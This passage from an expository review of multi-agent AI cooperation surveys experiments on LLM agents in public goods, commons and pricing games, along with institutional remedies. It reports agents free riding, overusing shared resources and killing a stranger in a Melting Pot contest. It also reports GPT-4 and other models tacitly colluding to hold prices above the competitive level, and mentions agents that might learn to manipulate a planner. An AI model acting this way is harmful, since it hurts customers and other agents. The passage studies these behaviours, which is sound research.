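| Model | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Punishments per reward | Free riding | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% | 41.4 |
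| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% | 39.8 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models struggle to cooperate. Every reasoning model they tested contributed less on average than any of the non-reasoning models, but only the two o1 models free rode most of the time. At its low and medium settings, o3-mini mostly gave about half its tokens each round. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and o1-preview and the high setting of o3-mini had only one run each. The results are good evidence that o1-mini free rides in this game, but weak evidence about reasoning in general.

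Changing the rules had little effect on the difference between Llama and o1-mini. When the multiplier rose from 1.6 to 2.5, which reduces the loss from contributing, o1-mini contributed only 1.4 tokens. Describing the game as a community project reduced o1-mini's free riding from 69% to 46%. Each variation was run once.

Enforcement can cost more than it brings in. If nobody contributed or punished, each agent would earn 40. An average contribution of 18.7 should raise this to 51.2, but Llama's agents earned 46.8. Punishment must account for the loss, because rewards only move tokens between agents, while each token spent on punishment destroys 4 in total. With o3-mini at its high setting, agents earned 37.0, less than the 40 they would have earned if they had all done nothing. GPT-4o earned the most because its agents contributed a fair amount and used only rewards.

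In an earlier study of a similar game, people punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded and contributed an average of 18.3 tokens. With every model, the agents rewarded more often than they punished. Llama's high contributions may therefore not have been a response to the threat of punishment.

### Newer models and paid enforcers

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment with newer models, but related results suggest that reasoning does not determine whether a model cooperates. Tewolde reports that recent models defected in one-shot dilemmas with or without reasoning enabled, though those agents were told to maximise their own points.

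Two studies of smaller models found that the option to punish did not help. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, gave groups of four the same endowment and multiplier as in Fehr and Gächter's game. The option to punish lowered final contributions in four of nine models, by as much as 53% of the endowment. Contributions fell furthest in the models that punished most. This correlation does not show that punishing caused the fall, because falling contributions could also provoke punishment. Most of the models had little free riding to correct, since their contributions usually stayed level or rose without punishment.

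Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found no gain from punishment in Qwen 2.5 models of any size, compared with a gain of about 12 tokens among people. The paper is a working draft that covers one family of models, and Teo asks others to replicate the result.

A designer can settle who will punish by giving one agent the job. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), five agents played 20 rounds with a manager that saw every contribution and could punish or reward the others at its own expense. Adding the manager raised the share of decisions in which Grok 3 contributed something from 16% to 100%, and the share for Qwen Plus from 0% to between 56% and 76%.

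Most of this improvement may come from communication, because the groups with managers could exchange messages and the baseline groups could not. In a separate test without a manager, messages alone raised Grok's cooperation rate to 95% and Qwen's to 62%. Groups that mixed models give a fairer comparison, since they could communicate with or without a manager. Removing the manager lowered cooperation by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every mix that included Qwen, and hardly at all in the mix without Qwen. These figures still count a contribution of just one token as cooperation.

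A manager that pays for the punishments it imposes still has a reason to punish too little, and a salary that doesn't depend on its actions does not change that. When Seyedin and colleagues paid elected managers 5 tokens a round, the salary made the job worth competing for. Qwen's private deals rose from 12 to 26 per 100 decisions, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, which had made none before, began offering favours in exchange for votes. Elections also did little to discipline managers. In single-model groups, the agents re-elected their manager in all 27 elections.

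## Managing a common resource

Overuse can permanently destroy a common-pool resource such as a fishery. The designer therefore has to limit what agents take, or give them a reason to limit it themselves.

### How overuse destroys a stock

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches at the same time, and the remaining fish then double, up to that limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends for good.

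Five agents share a lake with 100 tons of fish, and the fish they leave each month double. If each agent catches 10 tons a month, 50 tons remain and grow back to 100, so the group can fish at that rate forever. If each catches 15, only 25 tons remain, and they grow to 50. When the agents try to catch 15 tons each again the next month, they empty the lake. Each ends up with 25 tons in total, compared with the 120 it would have caught in a year at 10 tons a month.

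An agent might still overfish because the whole group shares the resulting loss. Suppose all five agents catch 10 tons and one of them takes an extra ton. The lake then holds 98 tons the next month instead of 100, and the group must catch 2 tons less than usual to refill it. If the agents share this cut equally, the overfisher loses 0.4 tons and the others lose 1.6 between them. Counting its extra ton, the overfisher gains 0.6 tons overall, while the group as a whole loses 1. An agent with the lake to itself would bear the whole cut and have no reason to overfish. With *n* agents, the overfisher's share of the cut is 2/*n* tons, so it gains only in groups of three or more. Group size also mattered in Commons Harvest.

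A rule can also fail even though agents follow it. Suppose the agents catch 55 tons in the first month by mistake and then keep strictly to 10 tons each:

| Month | Stock at the start | Catch | Left after fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 55 | 45 |
| 2 | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| 3 | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| 4 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

A limit of half the current stock would have held the lake's stock at 90 tons, and a slightly lower limit would have let the stock recover. The designer therefore needs a rule that changes with the state of the resource.

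### Quotas, charges and permits

The simplest rule is a quota. On the lake, each agent might be allowed to catch up to a tenth of the current stock. The designer has to measure the stock and know how fast it grows to set this limit, and has to see every catch to enforce it. The designer doesn't need to know what the fish are worth to each agent, but because the quota ignores this, an agent that urgently needs fish can catch no more than one that hardly needs them.

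Merely suggesting a limit is unlikely to be enough. *From self-interest to collective action* (Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that offered people default amounts to take from a shared resource. A low default reduced use at first and a high one increased it, but both effects faded, and the low default's faded faster.

The designer can instead charge agents for the harm they do to others, an idea that the economist Arthur Pigou developed in 1920. On the lake, the charge would be worth 1.6 tons of fish for each ton above 10. An agent that overfishes by a ton would then lose 1 ton, the same amount the group loses, instead of gaining 0.6. The first 10 tons should be free because they do no harm, and selfish agents would stop fishing if they were charged 1.6 for every ton.

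Clarke's tax follows the same principle, and both require the designer to know how much harm an agent does. If a job on a computing cluster delays 20 other jobs by an hour each, and an hour's delay costs each owner 0.5, the charge should be 10. Only the owners know how much a delay costs them, and they may exaggerate to keep others off the machines.

With tradable permits, the designer fixes the total catch and lets the agents decide who uses it. Suppose each of the five agents receives ten one-ton permits, and a ton is worth 3 to agent A and 1 to agent B. If A buys five permits from B at 2 each, each of them gains 5, and the total catch is still 50 tons. The designer needs to know the safe total but not the agents' values. However, a rich agent could buy up permits to shut out its rivals, and an owner could collect extra free permits by opening more accounts.

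The choice between a limit and a charge also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that when the designer is unsure how much users value a resource, a limit tends to do better than a charge if harm rises steeply with use, and worse if it rises slowly. For example, a lake close to collapse needs a limit, while a charge may suit a computing cluster on which each extra job adds about the same delay.

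### Rules that users make themselves

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems for generations, often without private ownership or control by the state. She found eight principles that the lasting ones tended to share:

1. It is clear who may use the resource and where its boundaries lie.
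2. The rules suit local conditions, and users' duties are in proportion to their benefits.
3. Most users can take part in changing the rules.
4. Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and increase with the seriousness of the offence.
6. Users have quick and cheap ways to settle disputes.
7. Outside authorities respect the users' right to make rules.
8. In large systems, small groups manage their own parts within larger organisations.

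The teams that share a computing cluster might set its job limits, read a common usage log, and cut an offender's allowance by a tenth before resorting to suspension. Users often know things about the resource that an outside designer would have to find out. But the people in Ostrom's communities expected to live beside one another for years. An owner can replace a software agent overnight, so the penalties and the record of offences should apply to the owner.

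| Rule | What the designer needs to know | What someone has to monitor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotas | The stock and how fast it recovers | Each agent's use | Ignores differences in need |
| Charges | The harm that each agent's use does to others | Each agent's use, and payments | A wrong price leads to too much or too little use |
| Tradable permits | The safe total | Each agent's use, and who holds the permits | A few agents may buy control |
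| Users' own rules | Who the users are | Each user's behaviour, with users doing the monitoring | Users may fail to agree |

### Commons made of software

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* (Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues) applies these ideas to AI systems. The poster, from a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, lists open-source codebases, public databases and computing power as "artificial commons" that agents already share. It argues that agents can each be well aligned and still overuse such a resource together. Its examples are not documented collapses, so they show where overuse could occur but not how often it does.

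Shared resources recover from overuse in different ways. When agents stop flooding a cluster or a database with requests, its full capacity returns at once. The overuse wastes time but destroys nothing, and the designer can correct a badly chosen charge for access the next day. A codebase recovers more slowly. If agents submit careless changes faster than reviewers can check them, the faults accumulate and make later work harder.

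*Sustainability is possible despite greed* points out that overuse depends on an assumption users rarely state, that more effort brings a larger share of the harvest. In software, unlike in a lake, the designer can also make this assumption false. A scheduler can divide machine time equally among owners, however many jobs each submits, so an agent gains nothing by flooding the queue.

### Language models on the lake

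Piatti and colleagues gave each model five runs in each of three versions of GovSim: the lake, a pasture and a river that factories pollute. The instructions avoided encouraging either greed or cooperation. These models did best:

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived | Average gain per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 58.5 |
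| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 31.5 |

Each agent would have collected 120 units over the year by taking 10 a month. The other models in the main comparison never made the resource last the full year, and several used it up almost immediately.

Four of the better models overused the resource by 22% more when they could not talk between harvests. When they could talk, more than half of their messages were negotiation, and in most conversations they agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one.

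The researchers also tried a prompt based on universalisation, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. It stated that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a given amount. Groups survived four months longer on average, and each agent gained 29 more units. But the given amount was the sustainable limit, so the prompt may have helped by removing the need to calculate it. When models chose a catch alone in a separate test, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time.

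Cooperation was also easy to disrupt. When a newcomer told to maximise only its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. In one run that went well, the newcomer took a large first catch, and the others then persuaded it to take less.

All of these models are now old. *Theory of Scene* (2026) makes the test harder by removing the discussion and the universalisation hint, so agents must decide using only the current stock and past harvests. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) uses a similar game, in which four agents share a pool of $120 that doubles after each round. Agents with equal power kept the pool nearly full. When some had more power than others, it collapsed earlier and more often. This result suggests that giving one agent more power can put a shared stock at risk, although a manager raised contributions in some public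 goods experiments.

### Agents that write their own laws

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) directly tested Ostrom's third principle, that users can change the rules, with language models. Five agents on a GovSim lake could propose laws as short computer programs. Software tested each proposal on a copy of the simulation and showed the agents a preview of its effects. If a majority approved, the law ran automatically in every later round. Laws could limit catches, impose fines, move fish between accounts or remove an agent from the group.

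Each agent needed 7 tons a month, and one that could not cover a shortfall from its savings starved. The standard lake could supply 50 tons a month, more than the 35 that five agents needed. In two harder versions, its capacity shrank until it could supply only 32.5 or 28 tons. The table gives the share of runs that lasted 12 rounds without starvation, with 40 runs in each row across eight models:

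| Final sustainable catch | Who makes the rules | Runs without starvation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Nobody | 52.5% |
| 50 | Majority vote | 75.0% |
| 32.5 | Nobody | 5.0% |
| 32.5 | Majority vote | 5.0% |
| 28 | Nobody | 0.0% |
| 28 | Majority vote | 2.5% |
| 28 | Majority vote, with extended reasoning | 27.5% |
| 28 | One agent alone | 15.0% |
| 28 | Majority vote, with a reserve of 100 | 27.5% |

Self-government seemed to help when fish were plentiful, but the improvement was no longer statistically significant after correction for six comparisons. Self-government did not help much when fish were scarce.

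A catch of 28 tons feeds exactly four agents. The agents often proposed removing a member but almost never approved it. Across the three lakes, 35.4% of proposed catch limits passed, compared with 1.6% of removals when the preview named the agent to be removed. To find out why, Rehm took one law from an earlier run and put versions of it to a vote. The law passed 8% of the time when the removal was immediate and the preview named the agent, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen later and the preview showed no effects. Showing agents the full program did not close this gap, although most of them described the removal in their own words.

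The agents' reluctance to expel one another may not be a fault, since few designers would want them to do it readily. Extended reasoning and a reserve had the same success rate, but all 11 successful runs with extended reasoning involved removing members. With a reserve, 10 of the 11 successful groups kept all five members because the agents voted to share out the reserve. A reserve of 100 covers a shortfall of 7 a month for 14 months, longer than the game lasted. On a real cluster, spare capacity could give agents time to adapt without making them decide whose work to stop.

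### Letting a learning system set the rules

Designers can also train a program, called a planner, to choose the rules. Training has two levels:

1. The planner sets a rule, such as a schedule of tax rates.
2. The agents act under that rule, and each learns to increase its own reward.
3. The planner receives a reward based on its objective, such as the group's welfare, and adjusts the rule.
4. The agents adapt to the new rule, and the process repeats.

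Training a planner to set taxes while agents learn to respond is unstable because the planner and the agents keep changing each other's situation. A good tax may look bad because the agents haven't yet learned how to respond to it. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) therefore trained in stages. They introduced the cost of working gradually, then exposed the agents to highly random taxes so that they learned to respond to many different rates. The planner started to learn only after these stages.

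The agents in this simulated economy gathered wood and stone, traded, and built houses. The planner set the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each of ten tax years, and the system shared the revenue equally among the agents. The main comparison was with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. In a simple economy where that formula is optimal, the planner learned nearly the same taxes. In the richer economy, it did better than the formula on both of the objectives that the researchers tried:

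| Number of agents | Gain in total utility, with more weight on low earners | Gain in equality × productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 12% |
| 10 | 2% | 8.6% |

One reason is that the formula assumes agents do not affect one another's incomes. In the simulation, a high tax on the best builder led it to buy less wood and stone, which lowered the incomes of gatherers who earned far too little to pay that tax.

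The agents also learned to avoid tax. The planner charged its highest rates on middle incomes, so agents bunched their earnings into certain years. Suppose the rate is 10% up to 40 coins, 50% from 40 to 160, and 10% above that. An agent that earns 150 in each of two years pays 118 in total, while one that earns 40 and then 260 pays 78. The planner still beat the formula, because it had trained with agents that avoided tax in such ways.

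### Learning rules for people

Every participant in the AI Economist was a program, but Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a planner for human players in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*. Four people played the public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6. One received 10 coins a round, and the other three each received the same amount, which was at most 10. The planner divided the pot and was trained to win the players' votes.

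Training on people directly would have taken too long, so the researchers first trained neural networks to imitate human players and then trained the planner on these imitations. Groups of new players tried the learned rule and a rival for ten rounds each, then voted on which to play again. The learned rule won the following shares of the vote:

| Rival rule | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
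| Equal shares for everyone | 66.2% |
| Each player gets back 1.6 times its own contribution | 60.8% |
| Shares based on the fraction of its coins each player contributed | 54.5% |
| Division by trained human referees | 63.3% |

The learned rule also paid players according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, which favoured those who started with less. But it gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. Its lead over the closest rival disappeared when the starting amounts were most unequal.

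*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) put a planner in charge of a resource that players could destroy. In each of 40 rounds, the planner divided up to 200 units among four people, who kept some and returned the rest. Returned units grew by 40%, and the pool could not exceed 200. If the planner handed out all 200, the players had to return about 143, or 71%, to refill the pool. Players could take only what the planner allocated, so the planner was in effect setting quotas.

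Two simple rules for dividing the resource failed in opposite ways. When shares were equal, players could free ride, and only 5% of games lasted to the end. When each player's share was proportional to what they had returned in the previous round, 60% of games lasted to the end, but never with all four players still taking part. Anyone who returned nothing received nothing in the next round, so they could never contribute again.

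The learned planner produced about 150% more for the players than the proportional rule, with less inequality. Of its games, 65% lasted, and all four players were still active in more than half of those. The planner was strict when the pool was low and generous when it was full. When players returned too little, it usually excluded them for one to five rounds and then made them a larger offer to draw them back. These short penalties resemble Ostrom's fifth principle more closely than the permanent exclusion under the proportional rule.

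The researchers also condensed this behaviour into a formula that people could understand. It mixes equal and proportional shares, giving equal shares a weight of

*w* = (*R*/200)²²

where *R* is the size of the pool. At 180 units, equal shares have a weight of only about 10%, and at 200 the division is completely equal. In a new experiment, there was no significant difference between what players earned under the formula and under the learned planner, and the formula produced less inequality. In this case, the designer could learn from a trained planner without having to deploy it.

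### When the agents change

A planner trained on one population of agents may set rules that fail with another. To test this, Koster and colleagues trained a second planner for the 2022 game on simulated players that learned to maximise their own earnings. When starting amounts were unequal, this planner paid out mainly to the three poorer players. The richest human player then quickly stopped contributing, which left less for everyone, including the players the rule favoured. Overall, 57.2% of people preferred the first planner, which was trained on imitations of humans. The two planners did about equally well when starting amounts were equal.

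Better models of the agents can help. The imitation players in the 2025 study correctly predicted how people would respond to the new formula, although the players' training data contained no games that used it. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that infers hidden differences between agents, such as their skills or preferences. One part of the system estimates these traits from complete records of past behaviour. Another learns to make the same estimates from the record so far, so the planner can use them while the agents are still acting. The planner also trains in a learned simulation, which reduces the number of trials it needs with the agents themselves.

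The researchers tested the method on three tasks: placing five facilities for eight agents on a grid, regrouping four agents into teams every ten steps, and setting taxes for four agents in the AI Economist. In the first two, the planner earned more than the other learning methods and needed fewer training steps. In the third, it matched the productivity of ordinary reinforcement learning and produced more equality. None of these tasks involved a resource that agents could exhaust. The method also assumes that each agent's traits stay fixed, which doesn't hold when an owner replaces one language model with another.

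Agents may also respond in ways the simulation does not allow. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the AI Economist's advantage depends on agents not doing so. The simulated agents could shift income between years but could not open a second account or leave the economy. Language models also respond to wording. In Rehm's experiments, a single added sentence could move agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. A planner that had learned only how agents respond to payoffs would not have predicted this. A planner that kept learning after deployment could adjust, but agents might then learn to manipulate it, for example by working less whenever taxes rose.

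### Who chooses the objective

The objective a designer gives a planner can matter more than how the planner is trained. In the AI Economist, even the ranking of ordinary taxes depended on the objective. The Saez formula always scored higher than a version of the US federal income tax on the measure that favoured low earners, but often scored lower on equality times productivity.

Letting the affected people vote is one way to decide without researchers imposing their own values, but, as Koster and colleagues acknowledge, a majority can then benefit at a minority's expense. They suggest adding protections for minorities to the planner's objective, and say that elected people, not the AI system, should implement policies. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue on their poster that people should have a say in the values of these systems for as long as they bear the consequences. *Designing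 Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) calls for legitimate human authority over the goals of groups of agents and the risks they may take.

The people affected may also value things that the objective leaves out. In the 2025 study, the planner's objective was the players' total earnings. A retrained version earned them more than the simple formula did, but the players clearly preferred the formula and judged it fairer and easier to understand. Their instructions explained how the formula worked but mentioned only the planner's goal, so the explanation may account for some of the preference.

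## Testing whether the design holds up

A design that works with the agents and tasks its designer tested may fail after deployment, when new agents join, owners upgrade old ones and the tasks change. The designer can look for such failures in advance by making these changes in tests and measuring how much worse the system performs.

### The share of welfare kept

Robustness here means the share of welfare that a group keeps when one stated condition changes. To measure it, the designer first scales welfare from 0 to 1. Willis and colleagues (2026) set 0 at the lowest total payoff possible in the game and 1 at the highest.

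In the four-agent public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6, total welfare is 40 if no one contributes (0 on the scale) and 64 if everyone does (1 on the scale). If one agent free rides, the total falls to 58, or 0.75, which means the group keeps 75% of the gain from cooperation. Dividing 58 by 64 would give 91%, which is misleading because the same method would give four free riders 63%, even though they gain nothing from cooperation.

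The same measure works for competitive schemes if the designer looks at what the competition is supposed to produce. The payoffs in a zero-sum game always add up to zero, so their sum cannot show whether a contest still works. In the earlier example of two agents competing for a prize, the designer wanted output, and the change in conditions was that sabotage became possible. If 0 is the value of producing nothing, the results are:

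| Reward | Net value without sabotage | Net value with sabotage possible | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Prizes of 20 and 0 | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Prizes of 15 and 5 | 7.5 | 5 | 67% |

The smaller gap between prizes makes the contest more robust, but it reduces the contest's value by a quarter when nobody can sabotage. Designers therefore need to know the starting value as well as the share kept under sabotage, because a scheme can keep most of its value and still achieve very little.

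### Five tests

Public leaderboards are little help with this. Among the hundreds of benchmarks on popular leaderboards in April 2026, Tewolde and colleagues identified only two that concerned multi-agent systems. Designers will usually have to run their own tests, changing one condition at a time:

| Change | What to measure | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar partners | Payoffs of the tested agents and of the strangers, separately | Teamwork breaks down, or the tested agents gain at the strangers' expense |
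| A few defectors among cooperators | Total welfare as defectors replace cooperators one at a time | The first one or two defectors cause most of the loss |
| More agents | Welfare on the 0-to-1 scale at several group sizes | Welfare keeps falling as the group grows |
| More capable agents | Total welfare and the weaker agents' payoffs | The newcomers gain while the total falls |
| A changed task | Scores on tasks that nobody used during design | Scores are far below those on familiar tasks |

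The test with strangers has to cover both a stranger joining trained agents and a trained agent joining strangers. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) includes a cooking game in which a stranger takes one of the four places in a trained team. In another version, one trained agent joins three strangers who each try to do every job themselves, so it does best to work independently too instead of waiting for help.

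One owner may control several defecting accounts, so the designer should also test defectors that act together. When the group grows, the designer has to decide whether the shared resource grows with it. If ten agents fish a lake that can feed five, the stock may collapse because there were too few fish rather than because the design failed.

The easy test of capability is to replace one model with a newer one. A harder test is to train an agent specifically to exploit the others, as researchers did to find weaknesses in Go programs. In tests that change the task, it makes sense to vary the wording as well as the payoffs, because language models respond to both.

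### Two contests with unfamiliar partners

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition in which teams submitted agents for four grid worlds: Clean Up, a prisoner's dilemma arena, a planting game and a contest over territory. The organisers mixed these agents with their own, such as one that cleaned the river only when others were cleaning. A team's agents were in the majority in some tests and in the minority in others. Under the protocol in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), agents already know the physical environment, so the tests isolate the effect of playing with unfamiliar agents.

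Teams did not know how many of their agents would take part in each test. This made a strict division of labour risky. If some agents only cleaned the river and others only ate apples, a test might include only eaters. It was safer for every agent to do some of both.

In the final round, 8 of 23 teams beat the best of the organisers' baselines across 51 new scenarios. But the score counted only the rewards of a team's own agents, and high-scoring teams often left the strangers badly off. In one recording of the territory game, two agents from the same team killed the only stranger and then shared the territory. The winning entry consisted of hand-written rules for each world, including a way to tell teammates from strangers. The top two teams did very well in a few worlds and very badly in others, but this was not visible in their average over all worlds.

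Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a statistical model in *Beyond the high score* to estimate the abilities behind the scores. Top entries were more likely to do well in scenarios that did not call for cooperation, and some lower-ranked entries seemed better at particular kinds of cooperation. These estimates depend on how people labelled the scenarios, and the researchers recommend better labels. The recordings and the strangers' low rewards are more direct evidence that the contest partly rewarded the wrong thing.

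The next contest, in 2024, used language models in Concordia, a text-based simulator. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* that 25 teams entered. Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, and the teams wrote the code that managed its memory and prompts. The agents haggled over prices, organised a strike, chose a pub with friends, negotiated an alliance between villages and, as contestants on a reality show, played short games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The 14 final scenarios were new to the teams.

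The agents averaged 0.43 on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible score in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Only five did clearly better than a baseline called the rational agent. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Persuasion was the main ability that separated the best agents from the baseline.

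These scores are weak evidence about current models, since Gemma 2 is small and old and sometimes produced irrelevant text. Overfitting to practice scenarios is a more lasting concern. Several participants said that their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios, which suggests that the participants had fitted their code to them. A designer needs to know how an agent performs both among strangers and among familiar partners. Neither contest's ranking compares the two, so neither measures robustness as defined here.

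### Whether selfish strategies spread

Even if a group can absorb a few defectors, selection may increase their number, because providers may change the prompts or models of agents that underperform (*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, 2024).

Willis and colleagues studied this with hundreds of agents. They had three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) devise collective and selfish strategies and write them as programs, which avoided querying a model for every move. The programs played 20 rounds of a public goods game, a game about averting a disaster, or a game with a shared resource that regrows. Each program received the number of agents that had cooperated but not their identities, so it could not single out a defector.

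The researchers first mixed collective and selfish programs from the same model, in groups of 4 to 256. In the public goods game, welfare collapsed for Claude and GPT when the collective share was around 40%. Gemini's programs did well even in all-selfish groups, because its "selfish" programs often cooperated anyway. In the resource game, Gemini's programs did well in every mix of four agents, but in groups of 64 they reached only half of the possible welfare even when every program was collective. Testing a model in one game or at one group size can therefore give the wrong impression of it.

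Next came selection. Each of 512 simulated users started with one of the models and one of the attitudes. After each generation of games, a user compared payoffs with another user chosen at random and copied that user's choices with probability

1 / (1 + exp(own payoff − other's payoff))

where payoffs run from 0 to 1. A user copies an equally successful user half the time, and one that earned 0.2 more 55% of the time. Small random changes kept every option in play. The table shows the outcome after 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs:

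| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% | 6% |
| Averting a disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% | 40% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% | 16% |

Selfish strategies dominated all three games when groups were large. When groups are small, some consist entirely of cooperators by chance, and these groups earn so much that other users copy them. If half of all users are cooperative, about one in 16 groups of four consists entirely of cooperators, but almost no groups of 64 do.

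Part of the effect of group size comes from the payoffs rather than the number of agents. The researchers kept the multiplier in the public goods game at 2, so an agent loses 0.5 of each unit it contributes in a group of 4 and 0.97 in a group of 64. The experiment left out messages, contracts and reputations, and the models used little reasoning. The results changed with the strength of selection, although large groups remained at greater risk.

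Other studies suggest that the rules determine whether selection favours cooperation or defection. In CoopEval, selection favoured cooperation once agents had contracts, mediators or repeated interactions. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) reports that defectors took over a population by the second iteration when the prompts gave no explicit costs of punishment, while higher costs moved the population to cooperative strategies. The choice of model also matters. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025), models divided into egoistic and altruistic types, and this division persisted across different prompts.

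### How pricing programs learn to keep prices high

In all these tests, a loss of cooperation counts as a failure. In a market, it may be what the designer wants. Suppose two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 each to supply. In a standard model of demand, whose formulas Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, sets out, the equilibrium price for a single round is 1.47, and the sellers would earn the most together at 1.93. The formulas give these gains per 100 potential customers:

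| Price | Both sellers' profit | Customers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 44.6 | 71.5 | 116.1 |
| 1.93 | 67.5 | 32.7 | 100.2 |

The higher price raises the sellers' payoffs by 51% and lowers the total by 14%. Keeping the price high is a social dilemma for the sellers. Each earns about 34 if both do so, but if only one cuts its price to 1.66, it earns 41 and the other earns 20. The threat of retaliation can prevent such a cut, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Under grim trigger, the high price is stable if the chance of another round is at least about 0.4.

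In 2020, the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed that simple programs could learn such behaviour in this market. Each seller used Q-learning, which works as follows:

1. The program keeps an estimate of the long-run profit from each price it could set, given the prices in the previous round.
2. It usually sets the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another at random. These experiments become rarer over time.
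3. It sees its profit and adjusts the estimate towards that profit plus the discounted value of the situation it has reached.
4. The process repeats for a very large number of rounds.

The programs settled on prices above the competitive level, even though they could not communicate and nobody told them to cooperate. When one cut its price, the other cut its own, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

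Language models don't need such long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices in the same market for 300 rounds. Each copy received up to 100 rounds of past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. The researchers tested two prompts, running each 21 times. Both included instructions to seek the highest long-run profit and explore different strategies. One repeated that profit was important, while the other mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales.

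Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts. The prompt that stressed profit led to significantly higher prices, sometimes even above 1.93, and to profits close to the maximum. Neither prompt mentioned competitors' retaliation or suggested avoiding price wars, so a regulator who read them would have seen little difference between them.

The agents' notes offer a partial explanation. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such thoughts affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's plans with a warning against price wars and resumed it. The agent's prices rose substantially. This shows that worrying about price wars can cause high prices, but the 239 sentences were only 0.3% of the sentences in the agents' plans, so this worry may explain little of what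 the agents did unprompted.

### How general the problem is

Some economists doubt that the Q-learning programs were really colluding. A program that stops experimenting too early may keep its price high only because it has not discovered that a cut would raise its profit. Lee cites several studies that support this explanation, and one that found the outcome depended on whether a program also learned from the profits that other prices would have earned. This explanation fits the GPT-4 agents less well, because they answered correctly when asked whether lower prices sell more. Fish and colleagues report that their results hold with noisy demand, unequal sellers, different pricing programs and the newer GPT-5.2.

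Lee tested markets with four sellers and four inexpensive models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-5-nano and DeepSeek Flash. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the price that maximises joint profit is 2.05. Each combination had 20 runs of 200 rounds, with these results for the last 50:

| Sellers | Share of the possible extra profit | Average price | Runs with stable prices |
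|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

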